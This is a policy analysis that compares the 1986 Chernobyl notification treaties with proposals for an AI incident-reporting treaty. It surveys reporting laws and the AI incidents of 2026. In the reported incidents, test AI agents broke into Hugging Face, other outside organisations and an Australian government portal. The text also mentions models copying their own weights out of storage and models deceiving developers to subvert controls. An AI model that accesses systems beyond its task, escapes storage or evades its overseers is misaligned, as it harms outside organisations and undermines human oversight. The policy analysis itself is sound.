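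Heavier duties also gave other countries a reason to ask for something in return. Some developing countries wanted a binding duty of co-operation. Pakistan spoke of "unhindered access to nuclear safety technology", with suppliers obliged to provide information throughout the life of a plant. Industrialised countries were willing to mention co-operation only as an objective, or to make any duty depend on commitments against the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries were still arguing over this four months before the convention was adopted. The adopted text mentions technical co-operation only among its objectives, "where appropriate".

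The convention passed partly because its drafters softened its requirements. A state deciding when to close an unsafe plant may consider its whole energy supply, along with the social, environmental and economic effects. The convention has no sanctions and relies on reports and criticism from other parties. Its drafters called it an "incentive" convention, and Pelzer thought a stricter text would have put the whole idea at risk.

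The accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 shocked governments, which already had a host for negotiations and a treaty in force. Switzerland proposed amending the treaty to require states to design new plants to avoid long-term contamination outside the site, and to apply the same objective when looking for improvements to existing plants. Opponents included the United States and Russia, which both ran many old reactors.

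The attempt failed in February 2015. Instead, the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus, according to Liou's *International Legal Instruments Corroborate Liability, Safety Regimes*. The declaration isn't binding, but the parties committed to reflect its principles in their actions and to prepare their next national reports accordingly. This gives other parties an occasion to ask about old plants, but no right to have them improved.

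Neither the discussions of 1982 to 1985 nor those after the 2011 Fukushima accident produced a binding text. In the earlier discussions, the proposed duties were fairly light, but governments felt no urgency. After Fukushima there was urgency, but the proposed duty was expensive for states whose agreement mattered. Cost probably wasn't the only obstacle, because Fukushima was also a weaker shock to other governments than Chernobyl had been. Most of the radioactive material blew out over the Pacific, and nobody had to learn of the accident from a foreign monitoring station.

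The deadline also helped make the treaties' duties light. The experts of 1986 reduced those duties during the meeting because they needed every important government to agree within four weeks. The lighter duties in turn made the treaties quick to finish.

### The superpowers and the postponed questions

Agreement between Washington and Moscow was probably necessary in 1986, because either could have kept its allies away, but it was not enough to make a negotiation quick. The Cold War was over by 1992, and the United States and Russia both took part in drafting the safety convention, yet it still took two years. The remaining disputes had more to do with differences between rich and poor countries, or between countries with and without reactors. Heltemes worried, for example, that non-nuclear states might one day make up two thirds of the parties and vote for substantial amendments.

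Opposition from both the United States and Russia affected outcomes more than their support did. No negotiation in the table produced a strong new duty that both countries rejected.

Negotiators often postponed hard questions in the slower talks too. The experts on nuclear safety left out radioactive waste, on the understanding that governments would start talks on a separate treaty, which followed in September 1997. They also left out research reactors, for which the IAEA adopted a non-binding code in 2004. They even put off the rules for the national reports and review meetings, although several Latin American countries wanted to know what the reports and meetings would cost before signing.

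The drafters in 1986 finished faster because they could postpone more and still have a usable treaty. A duty to warn works without common safety standards or a compensation fund, but a convention on reactor safety that left out existing reactors would have missed most of the danger.

### What theories of crisis predict

Political scientists have asked similar questions about domestic policy and about wars. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), studied how subjects reach the top of the US government's agenda. He described problems, proposals and politics as three streams that mostly run separately. Occasionally a policy window opens, and people who have promoted a proposal for years can attach it to an urgent problem. The window closes when attention moves on or the officials in charge change.

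Kingdon's account predicts quick action on subjects for which someone already has a solution ready. The guidelines of 1984 and 1985 fit that prediction, and the Joint Protocol fits it even better. Experts proposed the protocol in 1974, but it found little support, and they revived it in 1984. In September 1986 experts from the two sponsoring organisations agreed that it was the most practical solution, and governments adopted it two years later.

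The safety convention fits Kingdon's account less well. By April 1986 the IAEA had already prepared five safety codes and 55 guides, so the material for a treaty existed. But governments responded in 1988 by updating the codes, which remained non-binding, and the proposal that led to a convention came only around 1990. Kingdon could answer that the politics were not right until the Soviet bloc collapsed, which gave Western governments a new reason to worry about its reactors and new partners to negotiate with. That is plausible, but it means that a second window opened, which nobody could have counted on in 1986.

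Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines "focusing events", which are sudden, rare, harmful events that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. He compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Such events reliably attract attention, but whether policy changes depends heavily on whether organised groups are ready to use them. On this view, the Board met in May because of Chernobyl, and it produced a mandate because the IAEA's staff, the governments that wanted to save nuclear power and the governments downwind were ready to use the accident. Birkland's account explains less about how strong the resulting text will be.

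William Zartman, who worked on armed conflicts, argued in *Ripe for Resolution* (1985) that enemies negotiate seriously when both feel stuck in a situation that hurts them and both can see a way out. His argument roughly fits what happened in 1986. It predicts agreement on warning, because the Soviet Union had lost credibility, Western governments were losing public support for nuclear power, and a duty to notify offered both some relief. It predicts trouble on compensation, because the costs fell on the victims' countries and the state that had caused them gained nothing by paying.

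A well-known weakness of Zartman's idea is that observers can easily call a moment ripe after the parties have agreed. The other two theories have a milder version of this problem. None of the three specifies how long a negotiation should take, so a treaty finished in four months and one finished in three years could both fit Kingdon's theory. The theories are more useful for asking who had a proposal ready and who would be hurt by delay than for forecasting.

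The seven negotiations compared above are too few for statistics, and they are not independent, since the same diplomats and officials worked on several of them. Most are in the table because they ended in a treaty that lawyers later wrote about. Accidents that led to no talks, like Windscale, are easy to overlook. In 1986 the shock, the deadline and the light duties were all present, so nobody can say how long the talks would have taken without one of them.

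With those reservations, the evidence best supports a combination of causes. The accident made governments want a text by a certain date, and they met the date by choosing duties they could accept without changing much at home. Once they had made that choice, the guidelines and the IAEA saved time. Superpower support seems to have mattered more as a condition for success than as a cause of speed.

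### Did governments return to liability?

The special session had referred the question of compensation for foreign victims to the Board. The issue is a good test of whether postponed questions get answered, because Chernobyl had made the need for compensation obvious.

Two treaties on compensation already existed, the Paris Convention of 1960 for Western Europe and the Vienna Convention of 1963, open to the whole world. Both make the operator of a nuclear plant pay for damage even if it was not at fault, and protect everyone else, such as equipment suppliers, from liability. In return, the operator's liability is limited, usually to what it can insure. At the time of the accident, the Paris Convention had 14 parties and the Vienna Convention had 9. The Soviet Union had joined neither, had no nuclear liability law of its own, and refused to pay any foreign victim.

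The first repair was narrow and took only eleven months. Neither treaty covered victims in the other's member states, and a country could not sensibly join both because their duties would conflict. The Joint Protocol of September 1988 lets a victim in a country under one treaty claim under the other, provided that both countries have joined the protocol. It may have been quick because it required no government to pay more for the same damage.

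Negotiating compensation for nuclear accidents took longer, from February 1990, when an IAEA committee began work, to September 1997. Some governments argued that only states could pay for an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, and wanted states to be liable alongside operators or instead of them. Others wanted to keep liability with operators, whose insurers could cover only a limited amount. The negotiators kept the operator's liability but raised the Vienna Convention's minimum from 5 million dollars, in the gold value of 1963, to about 430 million dollars at 2006 exchange rates. A state could cover half of this itself, and could start with a lower amount for fifteen years. The new rules also cover damage to the environment, and give people 30 years instead of ten to claim for injuries.

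A second treaty adopted on the same day, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, creates an additional fund that its parties pay into after a large accident. Half of the fund is for victims outside the country where the accident happened, which is close to what Luxembourg and Austria had asked for.

Few governments joined the amended Vienna Convention. About 80 states had negotiated it, but it took six years to get the five ratifications it needed, from Argentina, Belarus, Latvia, Morocco and Romania. Julia Schwartz, the head of legal affairs at the Nuclear Energy Agency, pointed out that only two of the five had any nuclear power stations.

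The supplementary convention also needed only five states to enter into force, but together they had to have 400,000 megawatts of installed reactor capacity, measured as heat, because the drafters wanted to ensure that large nuclear countries took part. Liou dates its entry into force to 2015, when Japan joined, almost eighteen years after adoption. The parties first met in 2018.

Suppose a reactor in Ukraine had failed in 2006, twenty years after Chernobyl, and its fallout had ruined a farm in Sweden. Both countries had joined the Joint Protocol by then, according to lists from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, so the Swedish farmer could have claimed compensation in a Ukrainian court. Nobody could have done that under a treaty in 1986. But Ukraine had not ratified the higher compensation limits, so the treaty guaranteed only the old minimum of about 50 million dollars for all victims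 together, unless Ukrainian law provided more. If the reactor had been in Russia, the farmer would have had no claim under the treaties, because Russia had joined the Vienna Convention but not the protocol.

Even after it was raised in 1997, the minimum liability limit would cover well under one per cent of Chernobyl's cost over its first two decades, which is estimated at hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments did return to the issue of liability, and foreign victims are in a better legal position than before. But the countries with the most reactors, whose participation would have made the most difference, mostly stayed out of the 1997 agreements for years.

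Austria, one of the countries that had asked for such rights in 1986, was still not a party to any of these treaties in 2006. It had written its own liability law, based on principles that contradict those of the treaties.

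## What rules for reporting AI incidents could a treaty start from?

The 1986 drafters took the core of their text from existing guidelines, which included a reporting threshold and a list of what to report. Drafters of a treaty on AI incidents at the end of 2026 would have some similar material, including an international definition, a common reporting form, and laws that make companies report to their own regulators. But none of it obliges one government to warn another. The hardest clause to write would probably be the one on who must give the warning, because an incident can involve a model from one country, a data centre in a second and a victim in a third.

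### Definitions, forms and laws

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has produced the nearest counterpart to the IAEA's guidelines. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard".

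The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* followed. According to the OECD, its staff began with 88 criteria for describing an incident and cut them to 29, of which seven are mandatory. A report is incomplete without those seven, but the framework doesn't require anyone to file one. The IAEA's 1985 guidelines were also only advisory, but they covered when a government should warn its neighbour. The OECD framework standardises the contents of a report and leaves each country to decide what to do with it.

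The G7, the same seven governments that called for a nuclear convention at Tokyo in 1986, also has a reporting framework, which came out of its Hiroshima process on AI. The OECD's *Common Reporting Framework of AI Incidents* describes it as voluntary. Developers use it to explain how they assess and reduce risks, so that others can compare their methods, but not to report accidents.

The binding rules are regional or local. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The Commission had expected its guidance on this rule to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In the draft guidance, the European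 Commission (2025) wrote that EU monitoring would follow the OECD framework "wherever possible".

Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for this. According to the law firm BCLP, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. For other serious harm, they have up to 15 days. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause.

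California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

| Rules | What counts | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Are other states told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Harm from developing, using or failing AI | Left to each country | Left to each country | No deadline | No duty |
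| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority | 2 to 15 days | No duty outside the EU |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code | Much the same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers of the most capable models | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | No duty outside the EU |
| California, SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Frontier developers | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No duty |
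| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents with frontier models | Large frontier developers | State government | 72 hours | No duty |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Nothing, since it covers risk management | Developers, voluntarily | OECD, which publishes the answers | No incident deadline | By publication only |
| Early Notification Convention | A release that may matter in another state | The state | States at risk and the IAEA | "Forthwith" | Yes |

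The shortest deadline in the European code is two days, about as long as the Soviet Union kept silent after Chernobyl. The comparison is a little unfair, since a company's report to its regulator is different from a warning to people in danger. But a government cannot warn its neighbours of an incident it has not heard about, so these deadlines would limit how fast any treaty could work.

### Laws that wait for harm

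Under the 1986 treaty a government must give warning when a release is likely, before anyone is hurt. Most AI rules apply later. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU AI Act with California's SB 53 and finds that both mostly require harm to have occurred. Its example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run a copy. Under SB 53 a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The developer may never learn of that harm, because the stolen copy runs on someone else's machines.

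In one case, SB 53 clearly requires a report even if nobody was harmed, which is when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The European code's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches may also cover incidents without harm, because a breach can be serious before it hurts anyone. The code also defines a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, though its deadlines apply to serious incidents.

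The size of the harm matters too. SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in property damage. Gomez and colleagues' example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm would fall below both figures.

They then wrote eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, and applied them to ten cases, some real and some adapted. By these criteria, five cases needed international co-ordination, two needed an alert to other countries, and three needed neither. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a cyber-espionage campaign in which a state's hackers used AI, but less well for harm that built up gradually. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised fake images an hour, but no single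 image would have met a severity threshold. The criteria covered the episode only because they allow related incidents to be counted together, which neither SB 53 nor the EU Act does in practice.

The people who designed the criteria ran this test on cases they picked themselves, so although it is good evidence of where definitions break down, it is poor evidence of how often they would. The nuclear drafters had even less evidence, since nobody at the final plenary in August 1986 tested the phrase "radiological safety significance" against a list of past accidents.

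### Proposals for an international channel

A September 2026 article in the magazine Foreign Policy took Chernobyl as its model. According to a summary by Iran's Mehr News, it called for a channel through which governments, AI developers and companies that rent out computing power would tell one another about serious cross-border incidents. Each would name someone responsible for managing an incident and give technical information to those affected.

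In the article's example, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, attacks a French company. The model runs in data centres in the Persian Gulf, so the company knows only that a powerful intrusion came from a third party's servers. The French government has very little time to work out whether this was a crime, an experiment that got out of control, or an operation by a foreign intelligence service. If it guesses wrong, it might respond with sanctions or a cyberattack of its own.

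A warning channel would help with one of those three possibilities. If a developer reported that its experiment had escaped, France could stop looking for an attacker. But France could learn very little from silence, because criminals and spies would not report themselves. A government might also pass off a failed operation as a laboratory accident. Fallout does not raise this problem in the same way, since states rarely contaminate their neighbours on purpose.

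On 13 October 2026 around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, they asked for an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents. Reporting containment failures would be compulsory, and the reports would eventually become public. Arab 48 (2026) counted 406 names on the published list and noted that the letter gives the proposed body no legal power over laboratories. Only governments could grant that power, and the signatories want the body designed in consultation with them.

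Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed, compared the idea to the investigation of air accidents, which lets a whole industry learn from one crash. He also thought that countries could co-operate on reporting without adopting the same regulations. His comparison suggests that the registry would do a different job from the 1986 notification treaty, because it could wait for careful reports while a warning has to be sent quickly. It looks more like the IAEA's 1983 trial system for sharing reports of unusual events at power plants.

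Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not evidence of a threat to humanity's existence. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter's description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which partly supports his view. This disagreement matters less for reporting than for other measures, because governments required notice of reactor accidents without first agreeing whether bad design or careless operators had caused them.

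*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommended a conditional treaty and called incident reporting procedures crucial. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found incident reporting and cross-border exercises relatively weak, and suggested building on the OECD framework and connecting it to emergency response. It pointed to Polaris II, an April 2026 exercise in which the World Health Organization had several countries practise sharing information and moving staff in a health emergency. The IAEA's 1985 guidelines had also recommended joint exercises, but the drafters of the 1986 conventions left them out.

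*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of two of the 2026 incidents, found that the organisations involved lacked a shared standard. It proposed a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of the evidence, and agreed terms for giving independent investigators access to it. As a precedent, it cites a procedure for using social media in emergencies that Israeli and Jordanian responders developed together and tested in a simulated earthquake. The two sides needed no treaty, which is encouraging, but they were state agencies and emergency services that already knew their counterparts.

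### Article 1: which incidents count

A treaty could start from Article 1 of the Early Notification Convention and change it as little as possible. It might then apply to an accident involving a listed AI system of a state, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction, if the accident causes or is likely to cause a release that may reach another state and could be significant for safety there.

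Drafters could adapt the list by replacing reactors and fuel plants with models trained using more than a certain amount of computation. The EU and California already identify the most advanced models this way. The threshold would need regular updating as training methods improve. Models whose developers publish the weights would be harder to cover, because anybody with enough computing power can run them. A state knows where its reactors are, but it may not know who within its borders is running a copy of such a model.

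"Release" has no good equivalent in AI. Stolen weights come closest, and the European Commission's code covers both theft by an outsider and a model that copies itself out of secure storage. But an agent can break into a foreign company without leaving its data centre, because it only has to send commands. So the article would have to cover what a system does to other computers, and it would then overlap with ordinary hacking, which governments themselves carry out and do not want to report.

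A cross-border requirement would also exclude few AI incidents. In the nuclear treaty, it excludes a spill that stays inside one country. But online services operate across borders all the time, and Gomez and colleagues found that continuous, worldwide harms always meet the cross-border tests in their criteria. A treaty on AI would then have to rely almost entirely on its severity threshold to determine which incidents countries must report.

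There is no agreed scale for the severity of AI incidents. Governments in 1986 disagreed about how much radiation was significant, but they measured it in the same units. Gomez and colleagues used a five-level scale on which Level 4 means severe harm. Neither the fake images nor psychological harm from chatbots reached Level 4 in any category, although regulators had clearly treated both as severe. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, and the scale had no rule for combining those scores.

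Military AI systems would probably raise the same dispute as nuclear weapons did. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty that would ideally cover both civilian and military models. But the criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested exclude whatever existing regulation excludes, so they immediately ruled out a case of military AI targeting. As a compromise, a treaty could copy Article 3 of the notification convention, under which states "may" report nuclear weapons accidents.

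### Article 2: who has to warn whom

The nuclear treaty puts the duty on the state whose facility had the accident. With AI, the duty could fall on several states. In the case of the French company, the data centre is in a Gulf state. If the developer were Japanese and the customer who started the agent were Brazilian, three governments would have some jurisdiction over the cause, and each could reasonably suppose another was dealing with it.

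A treaty could require every state that learns of an AI incident to report it, even if that produces duplicate reports. In 1986 the United States objected that several reporters could cause confusion, on the assumption that the state with the accident knew most about it. With AI, the developer may see the model's behaviour, the host may see the traffic, and only the victim sees the damage, so several partial reports would be worth some confusion.

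Private utilities owned most American nuclear power stations in 1986, and the early notification convention dealt with this by making states answerable for companies under their jurisdiction. This was workable because those companies held licences and had to tell their regulators about accidents. A Foreign Affairs essay summarised by Minval Politika objects to nuclear comparisons because private companies build AI, while states built and still control nuclear weapons. That objection is sound for weapons but weaker for reactors. The essay also points out that nuclear material is much easier to track than AI.

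Something similar now exists for AI in the EU and California, and soon will in New York. Elsewhere a developer or data-centre operator may have no duty to tell anyone. Even in California, a report goes first to a state office, which may share it with the federal government, and the law has no provision for telling other countries. The federal government would therefore depend on the state office for the information it needed to warn them. A treaty would need a clause that the 1986 drafters did not need, obliging each party to make its developers and data-centre operators report to the national government quickly enough for a warning to be useful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) drew lessons for such a system from nine cases in safety-critical industries, but it was concerned only with the United States.

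The victim of an attack may also not know where it came from. Sweden could detect fallout and follow the wind back towards its source, but a company that has been broken into may find only the address of a rented server. The 1986 treaty gives an affected state no right to question a government that has stayed silent, and the same limit in an AI treaty would exclude the cases where help mattered most. France would need a right to ask the Gulf state whether one of its data centres was the source, and to get a prompt answer.

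### Articles 5 and 7: what to send, and where

Article 5 carries over better to AI. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the European code requires a report to include a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role in it, corrective action and a root cause analysis. Updates are due every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

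| Article 5 of the nuclear treaty | Possible counterpart for AI | In the European code's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | Time, model and data centre | Mostly, but not the place |
| Assumed or established cause | Root cause | Yes |
| Quantity and composition of the release | Systems entered, passwords and data taken | Partly, under harm |
| Weather and water conditions | Software flaws that would let the agent spread | No |
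| Protective measures | Corrective action | Yes |
| Predicted behaviour of the release | Whether the agent is still running, and its likely next targets | No |

These reports leave out some of what a potential victim would need. Regulators use them to find out what went wrong and whether the company has done enough about it, and a four-week interval suits that purpose. Another country's cyber-defence team would want details of the stolen passwords and the software flaw within hours. It would also want them kept secret, because others could exploit an unrepaired flaw if it were published. Such details would probably have to be confidential by default, as reported information was under the 1985 guidelines but not under the 1986 treaty.

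Evidence of AI incidents also disappears faster than nuclear fallout, which stays in the soil for years. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that information pointing to a coming incident is often scattered and short-lived, and may be overwritten before the provider learns of the incident. An AI treaty would need a duty to keep logs, and the 1986 convention has no similar duty.

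Article 7, on contact points, would be the easiest to copy. Each government would name an office that answers at any hour, and the Foreign Policy proposal would add a contact at each large developer and host. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that US officials have already announced plans for an incident line with China, but a line between two governments would not help other countries, such as France.

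A treaty would need some organisation to keep the list of contacts and pass on messages. In 1986 the IAEA could do this, and both superpowers and China belonged to it. The OECD has done the most work on AI incidents, but China, India and the Gulf states are not members. A treaty could give the job to a new body or to an existing one with wider membership. Michael Kratsios, the Trump administration's science adviser, has said that the administration rejects "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, as quoted in Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*. That objection need not rule out keeping a list of contacts, which falls well short of centralised control.

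### A vague threshold did not stop the 1986 treaty

The nuclear drafters left "radiological safety significance" undefined, and the IAEA came close to defining it only in 2002. If governments followed the same approach, they could agree in a few weeks that a state must report an AI incident "of safety significance for another State" and work out the meaning later, even without a scale of severity for AI incidents.

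The argument is good but incomplete. A burning reactor clearly met the test, and some AI incidents would too, such as an agent breaking into hospitals' computer systems abroad. Governments could also list a few events that must always be reported. The International Health Regulations, for example, require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues' criteria apply the same rule to three events: a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of its system. The developer, at least, can recognise each of these before anyone is harmed.

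The 1986 treaty was vague about how serious an accident had to be, but precise about which state was responsible for it. A reactor has one location and one government responsible for it. If an AI treaty left both questions open, a state that wanted to stay silent could argue that the incident was minor or that another state was responsible. Letting governments judge the seriousness of their own incidents would also do more harm with AI, because neighbouring states have no monitoring stations to detect them.

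## Did the AI incidents of 2026 create a similar chance of quick agreement?

The AI incidents of 2026 reached heads of government within weeks or months, but by early December no international body had asked anyone to draft a treaty on reporting them. The IAEA's Board took that step 25 days after Chernobyl. The two most concrete international results were an incident channel between Washington and Beijing and a set of promises by American companies, and neither requires anyone to warn a third country.

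### The incidents

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three outside organisations during tests. Meta and Google also disclosed cases. Another OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government portal in June, but the government learned of it only in September.

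The Australian case comes closest to the problem that the 1986 notification treaty addresses, because a failure in one country affected another whose government did not know about it. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which carries Australian press coverage, the agent's task was to collect public health data. It accessed three government websites and also reached private files containing general data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government in September, through a low-level public email inbox. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, a week before the government received formal notice.

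OpenAI stayed silent for weeks after it found the breach, longer than the Soviet government's two days. But Australians were in no physical danger. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the privacy consequences as minor, and there was no sign that the agent had obtained citizens' personal data. Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns* reports that he still called the late notification "unacceptable".

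A treaty modelled on the 1986 notification convention might not have helped the Australian government much. The American government would first have needed to hear about the breach from OpenAI. It would then have judged whether the breach was significant for Australia, and could reasonably have decided that it was not.

### The same calendar, forty years later

The two conventions were adopted 153 days after Chernobyl. The same interval, counted from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, ends on 16 December 2026. The table compares the steps of 1986 with what governments had done about AI by the same number of days after the disclosure.

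| Step in 1986 | Day | Same day in 2026 | What existed for AI by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board orders two drafts | 25 | 10 August | No comparable mandate |
| Experts start negotiating | 86 | 10 October | US–China agreement to set up an incident channel, voluntary White House accord |
| Experts approve both drafts | 111 | 4 November | The same, with an Australian review under way |
| Special session adopts both conventions | 153 | 16 December | Australian recommendations, British proposal for an agreement in November 2027 |

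The choice of starting point makes little difference. Counting from mid-September, when the Australian government learned of the breach, would move the end date to mid-February 2027, but Britain, which has the most definite plan for a wider agreement, is aiming for November 2027.

The first agreement was between Washington and Beijing. On 25 September, day 71, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the channel the next day, but called it a channel for AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

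In November the channel was still a plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The threshold for an alert was also unclear. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the fund manager Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.

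President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account included a promise of more co-operation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

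In the White House accord of 29 September, six American companies promised to control their own models. CNA described the accord as having no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a board committee is to review its compliance. The controls are supposed to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", as happened at Hugging Face and in Australia. If the controls work, there will be fewer incidents, but the accord gives companies no new duty to report any that occur.

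### What Australia decided

Australia ordered its review in September and released the result on 10 November, which is fast for a government. The prime minister's department led the work with the cyber-security and AI safety bodies. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents, reports that the government released 18 recommendations but neither the review's findings nor the report itself. Other countries can therefore copy the proposals but cannot check the reasoning behind them.

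Recommendation 3 asks the Australian government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, so some newspapers reported that Australia would make reporting compulsory. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported more carefully that the recommendations created no new duty and set no start date. There is still some reason to expect a duty, because HeadTopics reported that Albanese said national standards due by the end of 2026 would prescribe how companies must notify the government, and that he promised a new regulator that could impose significant penalties.

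The length of the reporting period is undecided. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between when a software vulnerability is detected and when it is exploited had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is right, even a two-day deadline, the shortest in the European code of practice, would often be too slow to help the next victim.

Under the plan, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. The 1986 notification treaty offers governments no such incentive. But the review also proposed options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by a model, and a developer that fears prosecution has a reason to keep quiet. Whether companies report promptly will depend on how Australia words the two provisions.

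All of this concerns what companies tell the Australian government. A reporting rule could get Australia the next warning from OpenAI sooner, but the published recommendations would not require Australia to warn its neighbours. Within days of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Australia asked for binding treaties. This time it has started with its own law, which is reasonable because a government cannot pass on what companies do not tell it.

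### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in December 2026. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke at the United Nations in September, but he is pursuing an agreement on AI through the G20. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the plan on 22 September, 68 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. By contrast, the leaders of seven governments called for a nuclear notification treaty nine days after Chernobyl.

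Burnham gave details to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants a "Manchester Compact" at the leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. It would have four parts:

- humans keep control of AI systems and can intervene
- developers disclose risks and report incidents
- independent experts assess how well companies manage the risks
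- the public benefits from AI, for example in medicine

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait for that summit to act. But Britain is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 fails, Britain could reach the end of 2027 with neither an international agreement nor its own AI law.

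Politico interviewed people who knew about the discussions inside the British government, and few of them knew what form the compact would take, according to a Greek summary of its report, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Burnham's team was still working on the four principles in the weekend before the hearing. According to the report, a separate session on AI was not expected at the December G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency from the United States, and a former British G20 negotiator expected detailed talks only in 2027.

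### The conditions of 1986, one by one

Chernobyl contaminated food and frightened people in countries that had no say over Soviet reactors. The AI incidents have so far harmed organisations more than the public, and many became known only because a company announced them. The Australian breach was small even by the Australian government's account.

A cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which took services offline in late November, is a better candidate for a visible shock. Burnham said the speed and nature of the activity showed that the attackers had used AI tools. According to Politico's sources, the attack convinced him that the situation had become serious. But investigators have not established who was responsible. If criminals or a foreign state deliberately used AI, the attack was not an accident, and a duty to report accidents would not have produced a warning.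 Attacks like this may increase demand for rules on AI without adding much to the case for a notification treaty.

Burnham also said that Britain's cyber-security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, so it is hard to tell how many were serious or whether organisations had become quicker to blame AI.

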